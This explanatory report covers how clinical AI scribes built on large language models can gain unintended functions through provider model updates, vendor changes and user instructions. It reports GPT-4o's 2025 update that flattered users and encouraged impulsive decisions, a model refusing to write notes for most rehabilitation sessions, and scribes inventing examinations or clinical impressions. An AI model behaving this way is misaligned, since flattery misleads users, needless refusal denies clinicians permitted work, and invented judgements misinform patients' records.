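# Unintended functional change in clinical products built on large language models

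## What a clinical LLM product is made of and what counts as its function

An AI scribe is software that records a medical consultation and drafts notes or letters from it. UK health bodies call it an "ambient scribe" or "ambient voice technology", and Australia's regulator calls it a "digital scribe". The latest scribes draft with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Clinical products built on LLMs can start doing work that nobody bought, tested or approved them to do. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns in its opening checklist that such products "may introduce new functions unintentionally or through user-provided instructions".

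In the current version, published on 29 July 2026, NHS England warns adopters that a new function can appear without anyone intending it, and that users can accidentally push the product past its intended purpose because the instruction box accepts any text. Its examples of possible outputs are prompts that call for clinical action and feedback on the practitioner's own performance. It also warns that some staff may use scribes their organisation never approved. NHS England expects suppliers to build in safeguards, but it addresses the warning to adopters, who have to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log.

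### One consultation, layer by layer

Larkspur, an invented product, shows where a new function could come from. A group of GP practices has bought it only to summarise consultations. The vendor, the company that builds and sells the product, describes that job in the instructions for use and promises nothing more on its website. The vendor rents access to a language model it did not train from a model provider, which runs the model on its own servers. The practices are the deploying organisation, the body that puts the product into use.

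A 58-year-old woman sees her GP about a dry cough that has lasted three weeks. She mentions that she started ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, two months ago. The GP listens to her chest, says it sounds clear, and asks her to come back in two weeks if the cough has not gone.

A microphone picks up the conversation, and a speech-recognition model turns the audio into a transcript that labels each speaker. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) treats speech recognition and note generation as the two major components of a scribe, and states that transcript quality effectively determines note quality. If the model transcribes "ramipril" as another drug, every later step works from the wrong drug.

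Larkspur's software then assembles the input for the language model. The system prompt comes first. It contains the vendor's standing instructions, which tell the model to summarise the conversation and add nothing to it, and the GP usually never sees it. A template supplies the headings. The software may retrieve data from the patient's record, such as a list of medicines. It also includes the transcript and any instruction the GP has typed, such as "keep it short". The model receives all of this as one long text. Providers train their models to give the system prompt priority, but this is a learned tendency, and the model may not always follow it.

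The model returns a draft. An output filter may check it and remove, for example, any sentence that proposes a diagnosis. The GP reads, corrects and approves the draft, and the note enters the patient's record.

Real scribes are often more complicated. The telehealth product in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) writes three parts of the note in parallel, one of which draws on visits from the previous six months. It then checks each part with a second prompt, so one note takes six model calls. Its developers did not use the model for the examination findings section. Hyperscribe, the subject of *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), converts the transcript into instructions, then parameters, then commands, which are structured clinical actions. It uses the full patient chart only in the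 last step and logs every model call by stage. When a product has several prompts, a vendor can change one and leave most of the note looking the same.

The table sets out who can usually change each layer and who is likely to notice.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Practice (microphones, rooms); vendor (noise filtering) | Clinician, if speech goes missing |
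| Transcript | Vendor, or the supplier of its speech model | Clinician, if the product displays the transcript |
| System prompt | Vendor | Vendor; clinicians see only the effect on notes |
| Template | Vendor, practice, often the individual clinician | Whoever uses that template |
| Retrieved record data | Vendor; practice IT team | Clinician, if unexpected facts turn up in a note |
| User instruction | Clinician | That clinician alone, unless someone logs instructions |
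| Language model | Model provider; vendor, by choosing another version | Vendor, if it reruns its tests |
| Output filter | Vendor | Possibly nobody, if the filter merely stops catching things |
| Clinician review | Clinician, by habit; practice, by policy | Practice, through audit |
| Patient record | Practice; supplier of the record system | Later readers, including the patient |

Clinicians do use the layers open to them. *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scribe and the version of it that 198 emergency physicians used at Alberta Health Services in Canada over eight months. Of these physicians, 42% customised at least one template. The health service can also edit the prompts itself and keeps its own audit trail. Vaid and colleagues say that buyers of commercial scribes cannot audit how the model behaves. They built the alternative, so they have a reason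 to stress the contrast, but the table also shows that the buyer has little direct sight of the system prompt, the model or the filter.

Much therefore depends on the clinician who reads the draft. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, held a workshop on this subject in February 2026. Its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, records a worry about a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians check a scribe's notes less carefully the more accurate the scribe proves to be. NHS England tells adopters to ask how long the supplier keeps the audio, the transcript and the outputs. If the audio and transcript are gone, nobody can establish afterwards whether an odd sentence in a note came from the conversation or from the software.

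### Why a language model has no fixed list of functions

In conventional software, a programmer writes each function, so a program with no module for suggesting diagnoses cannot suggest one. A language model has no such modules. It repeatedly performs one operation, which is to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, pick one and add it to the text. Summarising a consultation, translating it and suggesting a diagnosis are all the same operation applied to different text. Larkspur's vendor made its summariser by taking a model that can do all of these things and writing instructions that make a summary the likely result.

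A product's function depends on the combination of model, prompt and input, and it can change when only one of these does. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) applied a note-writing prompt designed for primary care, unchanged, to rehabilitation sessions. One model, Qwen3-235B, declined to write a note for 28 of the 45 sessions, on the ground that the transcript was not a valid clinical encounter. Adding one paragraph to the prompt that named the setting and forbade refusal fixed this. The loss of function was easy to spot in this case, but a paragraph of the same length could also add a function. The MHRA workshop report acknowledges the general problem that the manufacturer's intent "does not always determine the LLM's output".

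### Why the same input gives different outputs

Even when no layer changes, two runs on the same consultation may produce different notes, mainly because of sampling. The model might assign a probability of 60% to "dry cough" and 40% to "persistent cough", and the software chooses between them at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable options. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

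On hosted models it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8.

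How much the output varies between identical runs depends on the model and the settings. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero, and at 0.7 nearly every run produced new text. Most of that variation is harmless rewording. Variation in the kind of action taken is more serious for a clinical product, and *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can happen. In that study, two small models placed orders in a simulated patient record, and each task was run five times with identical inputs. For the larger model at temperature 0.7, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything. In 26 of those tasks, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. The benchmark's score missed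 much of this variation, giving the same failing verdict to materially different behaviour in 22 of the 43 tasks.

The models in that experiment were far weaker than the ones commercial vendors can rent, and Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that the effect exists, not that their rates carry over. But the effect changes what one should look for. Because outputs are random, a function is something a product performs at some rate, which may be low without being zero. Suppose Larkspur adds a diagnosis of its own to one note in 500. A pilot that examines 100 notes has an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of finding none. If an update raises the rate to one in 20, the practices will see this as a new function, although strictly the product had it from the start.

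### Intended purpose, functional change and performance drift

To say that a function is new, one needs a statement of what the product is for. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) reproduces the legal definition. For most devices, the intended purpose is the use the manufacturer intends, going by its labelling, instructions for use and promotional materials. It is a matter of what the manufacturer has written, whereas the product's actual function shows in its outputs, and the two can diverge without anyone editing a document. The MHRA guidance accepts that a product built on generative AI may sometimes perform outside its intended purpose "with or without explicit user prompting". It adds that such outputs do not in themselves create a new intended purpose, though it expects manufacturers to design products that behave as described. (Whether a new function makes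 the product a medical device depends on separate legal tests. A scribe like Larkspur, which only summarises for a clinician to review, is one of the MHRA's examples of a product that is not a device.)

A functional change alters the kind of task the product performs, whereas performance drift is a change over time in how well it performs the same task. Larkspur's note on the woman with the cough could go wrong, or seem to go right, in three ways.

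After some months, Larkspur's notes begin to leave out medicines, and this one omits the ramipril. Larkspur is still summarising, but less well, so this is performance drift. Errors of this type are a familiar complaint about scribes. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported such mistakes from an investigation by the patient body Healthwatch England. *Beyond human ears* cites hallucination rates of around 1–3%, but notes that the figures vary a good deal with what each study counts.

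Larkspur's note is accurate, but it ends with a line that nobody in the room said: "Ramipril can cause a dry cough; consider an alternative." The advice is sound, and the GP may welcome it. It is still a functional change, because Larkspur has gone from recording a consultation to advising on treatment, and nobody has tested how often its advice is right. This is probably the hardest case to catch, since users have no reason to complain.

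Here the product performs a new task and does it badly. It ends the note with "Impression: post-viral cough, no further action," although the GP gave no such opinion. The line reads as though she had, which makes the next reader less likely to consider the drug.

The boundary between poor performance and a new function is not always clear. *One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and found that two of them had written physical examinations into notes of telephone calls. In one call the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still described the rash. The MHRA guidance gives hallucinated information as an example of performing outside the intended purpose, which would make this a new task rather than a bad summary. The workshop report blurs the line from the other side, using "model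 drift" for changes in performance "beyond validated functionality". A more workable rule is to classify invented text by what it would do if a reader relied on it. A made-up examination is a false report of an event, so it is a performance problem, however dangerous it is. A made-up impression supplies a clinical judgement that no clinician made, and if such impressions recur, the product has acquired a new function.

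Drift is remedied by restoring the old quality, whereas a new function requires a decision about whether anyone wants it. The better the new function works, the less likely an accuracy check is to prompt that decision. NHS England's guidance lists the two tasks separately, saying that adopters should make sure performance holds up over time and should also have a process for reviewing changes in functionality.

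### Three routes to a new function

Larkspur's line about ramipril could have any of three causes. The model provider may have replaced or adjusted the model, so the vendor's unchanged prompt now produces advice as well as a summary. The vendor may have changed the product, for instance by rewording the system prompt, connecting the medication list or loosening the filter. Or a user may have asked for it. For example, a GP might have typed "add anything I should consider", liked the result and saved the instruction for every later consultation.

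The routes also interact, which makes the cause of a change hard to establish from the note alone. A saved instruction that had little effect on the old model may start to work when the provider installs a better one, even though neither the GP nor the vendor did anything new that day.

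## Changes to the underlying model

Larkspur's notes can change even if its vendor changes nothing for a year and the GPs leave their templates and saved instructions alone. This is because the vendor rents the model from a provider. The vendor's software reaches the model through a web address and a model name, and the provider controls everything that runs at that address.

### From a model's name to its reply

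When Larkspur needs a note, its software sends the assembled text to the provider and names the model to use. The provider's system looks up which version that name refers to and passes the request to a group of servers. Each server holds a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and uses them to produce the reply token by token. The provider may also run separate safety filters on the request or the reply. The provider can change any of these stages, and a change that leaves the name and address the same is a silent update.

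The simplest change occurs when a provider points an existing label at a different model. Many providers offer labels that always refer to the newest version, which Google Cloud calls "auto-updated aliases". On 24 September 2024, according to a copy of Google's changelog in Apidog's *Google Gemini API*, Google released a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and pointed the "latest" label at it. A vendor using that label got a different model without changing its code. Vendors can avoid this by pinning, which means requesting a specific version by name. However, the name does not always show whether a vendor has chosen an alias or a pinned version. In Google Cloud's list, "gemini-2.5-pro" is both an alias and the version it points to.

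The provider can also retrain the model, for instance to make it refuse dangerous requests more often. Retraining produces new weights, and if the provider releases them under a new version name, customers who pinned the old version keep the old weights. Pinning does not cover a filter that runs alongside the model. If the provider tightened such a filter, Larkspur might stop producing notes for consultations about overdoses, even though its pinned model had not changed.

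A provider may also route requests for the same model name to differently configured servers, or to another model altogether, on purpose or by mistake. It may change how much work the model does before it answers. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that it will keep adjusting the settings for thinking time as its models evolve.

Finally, a provider can make a model cheaper to run through quantisation, which means storing its weights or doing its arithmetic with fewer digits. Even ordinary serving involves some rounding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company's models compute token probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant figures. In that format 0.401 and 0.400 become the same number, so two tokens with those probabilities would tie. Some customers suspect providers of quietly degrading models to save money. Anthropic says it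 never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

| Change | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Provider moves a label to a newer version | Yes |
| Provider retires the version | No, it only delays the change until the retirement date |
| Provider alters safety training | Yes, if the retrained model gets a new version name; no, if the change is to a separate filter |
| Provider routes requests elsewhere | No |
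| Provider compresses the model | Only if the provider treats the number format as part of the version |
| Serving system develops a fault | No |

### When the provider retires a pinned version

A vendor can pin a version only while the provider serves it. The table lists the terms published in 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*), Google Cloud and Microsoft, which also serves OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud.

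| Provider | Terms for retiring a model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months' notice for generally available models and 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews; faster if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models |
| Google Cloud | No fixed notice period; announces the date once the next stable version is out and blocks new access one month before retirement |
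| Microsoft | Generally available versions last at least 12 months, with 6 more for existing customers |

OpenAI does not always keep to its own minimum. On 14 October 2026 it gave notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. A user complained on the OpenAI community forum that this came "without required notice". Anthropic's notices stay very close to its minimum. On 23 November 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Within the notice period, a vendor has to choose a replacement, test it, adapt its prompts and tell its customers. It may also need to find out whether the change requires regulatory reassessment.

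Models do not last long by the standards of hospital software. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, one year after the date in the version's name. A practice that signs a three-year contract for a scribe built on Claude can probably expect at least two changes of model. The speech-recognition models that produce transcripts are retired on a separate schedule. OpenAI will shut down several of its own, including whisper-1, on 26 February 2027.

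Pinning also makes the eventual change bigger. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, so a vendor that has stayed on the August 2024 version now has to take on more than two years of model changes at once. A vendor that fine-tuned its own copy, by training the model further on its own examples, loses that copy along with the original. It also cannot simply repeat the training on a newer model, because OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning platform on 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down.

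On the retirement date, requests for the old model fail with an error at Anthropic and Google, which the vendor cannot miss. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, the automation company Make passed the warning on to its own customers, telling them that workflows using two Claude models would stop running. Azure may instead replace the old model with a new one without any error. According to the tracking service *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft began automatically upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments on 9 March 2026 and retired them on 31 March. The error is arguably safer for a clinical product, because a GP whose scribe stops working goes back to typing, while a scribe with a new model keeps writing notes that nobody has checked.

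The same model can also have different retirement dates depending on how it is accessed. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Anthropic warns that Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host. It emails customers who use its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Providers can also change the dates. Google Cloud postponed the retirement of one image model from October 2026 to March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A deploying organisation therefore needs to know both which model its scribe uses and which company serves it to find out when the scribe will change.

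### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known measurement of how a new model version can affect existing prompts is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), though the models it tested are now obsolete. The researchers gave identical questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT, and kept the temperature at 0.1 to limit randomness. The final results for GPT-4 are below.

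| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", an arithmetic puzzle | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writing code | Ran as returned and passed tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions needing several look-ups in Wikipedia | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
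| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles | Exact match | – | About 2 points higher |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. Its accuracy on the prime-number task, for example, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Randomness does not explain the differences. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions, whereas running the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June.

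On the medical exam, the clinical task in the set, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points between the two versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed. At most 8.2% of answers went from right to wrong and at most 4.0% from wrong to right, since some may have changed from one wrong answer to another. A vendor that looked only at the overall score would miss most of these changes. Answering exam questions is very different from writing notes, so the result shows that a new version can change medical answers, but not how often it would alter a scribe's output.

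The coding result is closer to Larkspur's problem. Chen and colleagues prompted the model to return only code. The March version did, but the June version added comments and wrapped its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running. After they stripped out the extra text, June scored 70% and March still scored 52%, so the newer version wrote better code even though it was worse at following the instruction to return nothing else.

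In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 three simple formatting instructions one at a time, and its accuracy changed by no more than four points between versions. When they asked it to both remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word, accuracy fell by 24 points between versions. Larkspur's system prompt also combines instructions, asking the model to summarise and to add nothing, so testing each one separately could falsely reassure the vendor.

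### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that many readers were wrong to take the first version of the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. They reasoned that a model's capabilities come from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which providers do not repeat, while its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent and can bring out or suppress a capability. A model may therefore stop doing something in response to a given prompt while remaining able to do it.

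Narayanan and Kapoor also found faults in the tests. The first version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed prime and the June version almost always guessed composite. They also objected that the coding test penalized the newer model for output meant to be more helpful.

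The final version of the study addresses part of this criticism. It uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. However, Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, including even numbers, which are easy to spot, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with small factors. The final version's explanation for the drop also partly supports the critics. Telling the March model to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4 points, while the June model mostly skipped the steps and its accuracy barely improved. The June model responded differently to the instruction, which does not show that it had lost the ability to reason.

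Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is more worrying than reassuring for a clinical product. Larkspur's vendor relies on one particular prompt to hold back capabilities the model has always had. If routine fine-tuning can change which capabilities a prompt brings out, it can give a summariser a new function without making the model more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a product can break when the behaviour of its underlying model changes.

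Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions, both available through the API at the time. A vendor that had pinned the March version would have kept the March behaviour until OpenAI retired it. Later writers sometimes cite the study as evidence of silent updates, though. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) wrongly says that the coding score fell without any version change.

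Not every change is large. *ChatLog* (2023) describes monthly and daily tests of ChatGPT on 21 language benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues note that most of the shifts it found were below 5%. But small average shifts can hide larger individual ones. Chishti and colleagues cite work by Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) on "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, even though the new one is better overall.

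Chishti and colleagues also ran a small test of their own. They put 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models by hand, three to five times each. Code for databases and logins held up well across versions, while tasks with strict output formats did not. Some models added explanations although the prompt asked for code only. One function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change in the provider's systems. With so few runs, ordinary randomness could explain that equally well, and they acknowledge that a customer often cannot tell the two apart. (Statistical tests can help with this, but they need many more runs.)

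### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two incidents in 2025 show more directly how a provider's checks can fail, because the providers published their own accounts. OpenAI described the first in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Its name stayed the same, as it had through earlier updates. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

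The cause lay in the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had made several changes at once to make more use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

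For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer an extra 0.2 points. The frank answer still scores 0.3 points higher after any one change, but after all three the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, and training pushes the model towards it.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the trial results, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours and ended about five days after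 the first users received the new model.

The account concerns ChatGPT, so the change probably would not have affected a scribe that called a dated version of GPT-4o through the API, but it would have affected a doctor who pasted notes into ChatGPT. The way the checks failed is still relevant to scribes. If a GP likes the unrequested line about ramipril and gives the note a thumbs-up, a vendor or provider that relies on such ratings will count the new function as an improvement.

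### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In the second case, the provider had not released a new model. Anthropic's account describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the full explanation to 17 September 2025, six weeks after the first fault began.

On 5 August, Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spread its load greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so users who had one request go to the wrong servers would probably have their next ones sent there too. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. It reached Anthropic's own platforms and Google's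 cloud by 16 September, and the rollout on Amazon's was still under way when the account was published.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on one type of server. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault, which came from rounding, was the hardest to find. Different parts of the software worked at different levels of precision and could rank different tokens as the most probable, so the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had put a workaround in place in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes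 returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic rolled the change back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake without lowering its final score. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Willison (2025) recalls an earlier serving bug that summer, which affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

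Pinning would not have helped, because the faults affected customers who were already using Sonnet 4's dated version name. Products that call the model several times per note would have been more exposed than the headline figures suggest. If a scribe makes six calls per note and each independently has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, about 5% of notes contain at least one bad call (1 − 0.992⁶). If the chance is 16%, about 65% do. Sticky routing would have concentrated the bad calls, so fewer notes would have been affected than these figures suggest, but each would have contained more bad calls.

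The faults Anthropic describes mostly caused performance drift, whereas the GPT-4o update, which came from retraining, changed the kind of answer the model gave. If this pattern is general, new functions are likely to come mainly from new versions, and a vendor that pins its product to one version faces the most risk when that version is retired and the vendor has to switch.

### How a more helpful model could make Larkspur advise

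The product and numbers in this example are invented. Larkspur's provider retires the pinned model, and the vendor switches to the recommended replacement without changing the system prompt.

In the example of the woman with the dry cough, the draft reaches the GP's plan for a follow-up visit under both models. The next token can either end the note or start another line. The model gives each option a score, and the difference between the scores determines the probabilities. If starting a new line scores *d* points lower than ending the note, its probability is 1/(1 + *e*ᵈ). For the old model, *d* is 6.2, so it adds a line in about one in 500 runs.

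The provider has trained the new model on ratings from a wide range of users, most of whom like an assistant that points out what they have missed. This training raises the score of a further line when the text contains something worth pointing out, such as a cough in a patient who takes ramipril. The instruction to add nothing still favours stopping, but *d* is now only 2.9, so the model continues in about 5% of runs and adds the advice about replacing the ramipril. The practices see a new diagnostic function that nobody switched on, because training has changed the relative scores of two tokens.

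The effect would vary between consultations. Notes on a repeat prescription would look the same as before, because the model would have little to add. The advice would appear mainly in consultations where a doctor might want it, so a vendor that tested the new model only on routine cases could easily miss it.

The opposite could also happen, because a better model may follow the system prompt more strictly and stop giving advice that the old one occasionally gave. In the Wikipedia task of 2023, GPT-4 scored low in March partly because it did not keep to the required format, and the June version did far better. The closest documented parallels to Larkspur's new line are the models that added text to code after a prompt had forbidden it. Formatting marks and explanations are very different from a suggestion about treatment, so these cases make the illustration plausible but do not show how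 likely it is.

In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) lists out-of-scope advice and instability under change as separate risks, and notes that one incident often spans several categories. Larkspur's new line falls into both categories. A team that tests for out-of-scope advice only before launch, and checks only accuracy after an update, would miss it.

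The vendor also can no longer suppress the line by setting the temperature to zero. At that setting, a line with a 5% chance would almost never appear, although one with a 51% chance would appear nearly every time. Claude 4.7 and later support only the default temperature, and Anthropic advises developers to steer the model through the prompt. To restore the summariser's earlier behaviour, Larkspur's vendor would probably have to rewrite the system prompt or tighten the output filter, and either step would change the product again.

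## Changes the vendor makes to the product

A vendor can change what its product does without changing the model, and customer requests and competitors' new features give it commercial reasons to keep doing so. Suppose Larkspur's model stays as it was when the practices bought the product, and only the vendor's own parts change.

### How each part can add a function

The system prompt is the easiest part to change, because it is only text. If GPs complain that Larkspur's notes sound timid, the vendor might add a line telling the model to write confidently and avoid hedging. A GP who tells a patient "this might be viral" could then get a note that gives a viral infection as the diagnosis. The vendor only meant to change the style, but the product would be making a firmer diagnosis than the doctor did. Delegates at the MHRA workshop of February 2026 distinguished similarly between an LLM telling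 a user "you may have this disease", which leaves the decision to the user, and "you have this disease", which they thought amounted to medical advice.

Adding a heading to a template can have the same effect. If the vendor adds an "Impression" heading, it appears in the note for every consultation, including the one about the dry cough, in which the GP gave no opinion. The model may leave that section empty or write "post-viral cough".

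The vendor might also let the software retrieve documents, such as the local prescribing guideline, so that notes use the approved names of drugs. But the guideline also contains treatment advice. If the model retrieves the page on ramipril, it can copy the advice for patients who develop a cough into this patient's plan. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medical devices in Australia, treats software's display of reference information as administrative, but not its use of that information to suggest a diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient.

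If Larkspur has access to the patient's record, either it or the GP must select what goes into a referral letter, because the record may hold hundreds of entries and the letter has room for only a few. If Larkspur makes the selection, rather than just typing up what the GP has chosen, it is determining which parts of the patient's history matter, and leaving out an old chest X-ray could mislead a specialist as badly as a wrong suggestion would. The TGA's examples of scribes that are not medical devices include one that drafts letters using the patient's record, on condition that the product does not determine what is relevant in it.

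Automatic actions change what happens after the model has written something. Suppose a GP says, "We might get an X-ray if this hasn't gone in two weeks," and a scribe records this in the note. If the vendor adds a feature that turns plans into orders, the software may request the X-ray the same day. The note is the same in both versions, so comparing notes would not reveal the change. The TGA describes a more extreme case, in which a scribe saves its notes without review, identifies the follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them.

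A new button in the interface can add a function. In another of the TGA's examples, a manufacturer promotes its scribe only for documentation, with a disclaimer that it makes no clinical suggestions. But users can ask for a summary with "insights", which include possible diagnoses and treatments, so the TGA counts the product as a medical device despite the disclaimer. The interface also affects how carefully clinicians check the output. If Larkspur's vendor replaces line-by-line approval with a single "approve all" button, clinicians are more likely to approve an invented impression.

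### Functions that vendors add on purpose

Vendors add many new functions deliberately. The MHRA workshop discussed two real products from companies in the AI Airlock, the regulator's programme for working with makers of AI devices on the problems those devices raise.

TORTUS is a scribe that extracts clinically relevant information from consultations and arranges it into notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I medical device, the lowest of the UK's four risk classes. Delegates at the workshop discussed when such a product stops documenting and starts supporting diagnosis or clinical decisions, which would probably put it in a different class. The boundary is hard to place partly because TORTUS already has to select what is clinically relevant. Delegates also said that there are no established regulatory standards for benchmarking scribes, and that connecting TORTUS more deeply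 to patient records makes its potential errors significantly more severe. For example, a wrong drug in the patient's medication list can affect every later prescription, not just one draft letter. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* describes the TORTUS project as exploring how to test and monitor LLM functions "operating at higher regulatory thresholds", which suggests that the company expects to go beyond documentation.

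Numan, a digital healthcare provider, has an LLM-based health coach called Nu, which it presents as a wellness tool. Numan planned to have Nu explain users' own blood test results. This could change Nu's function even if the model and its instructions stayed the same, because Nu would go from explaining what a test measures in general to making statements about one person's health. Delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary of a medical device once it interpreted someone's results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or claimed to do so. But they found the existing rules unclear on whether telling users that they are anaemic, rather than that they have low iron, counts as a direct diagnosis.

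The delegates also noted that the same words can have different functions for different people. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but they felt it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. If so, a vendor could change a product's function just by offering it to a new group of users.

Both cases concern functions that the companies were considering, and the MHRA presents the report as a record of the discussion rather than its policy. The cases show how hard it is to place the boundary, but in neither did a product cross it by accident.

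Heidi, an Australian scribe vendor, raised A$480 million in September 2026 to turn its transcription tool into a "care partner" that suggests clinical decisions and takes "supervised action", according to Information Age's *Australia's Heidi plans GP AI agents, nears unicorn status* (2026). Its chief executive, Thomas Kelly, described the shift as going "from documenting care to helping clinicians act on it". The company says clinicians have used Heidi in more than 175 million patient encounters. Because Heidi mostly runs its own models, its customers depend on one company to tell them about changes to both the product and the models.

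A change that the vendor makes deliberately can still be unintended for the buyer. A practice that bought a scribe to write its notes may receive new functions in an ordinary update without having decided that it wants them or checked that they are safe.

### Side effects of changes made for other reasons

Vendors can also change a product's behaviour without meaning to. On 16 April 2026, for example, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to make the model less wordy. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the line limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and text between the model's actions to 25 words. Combined with other prompt changes, the line made the tool worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. A broader set of tests later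 measured a 3% drop in quality.

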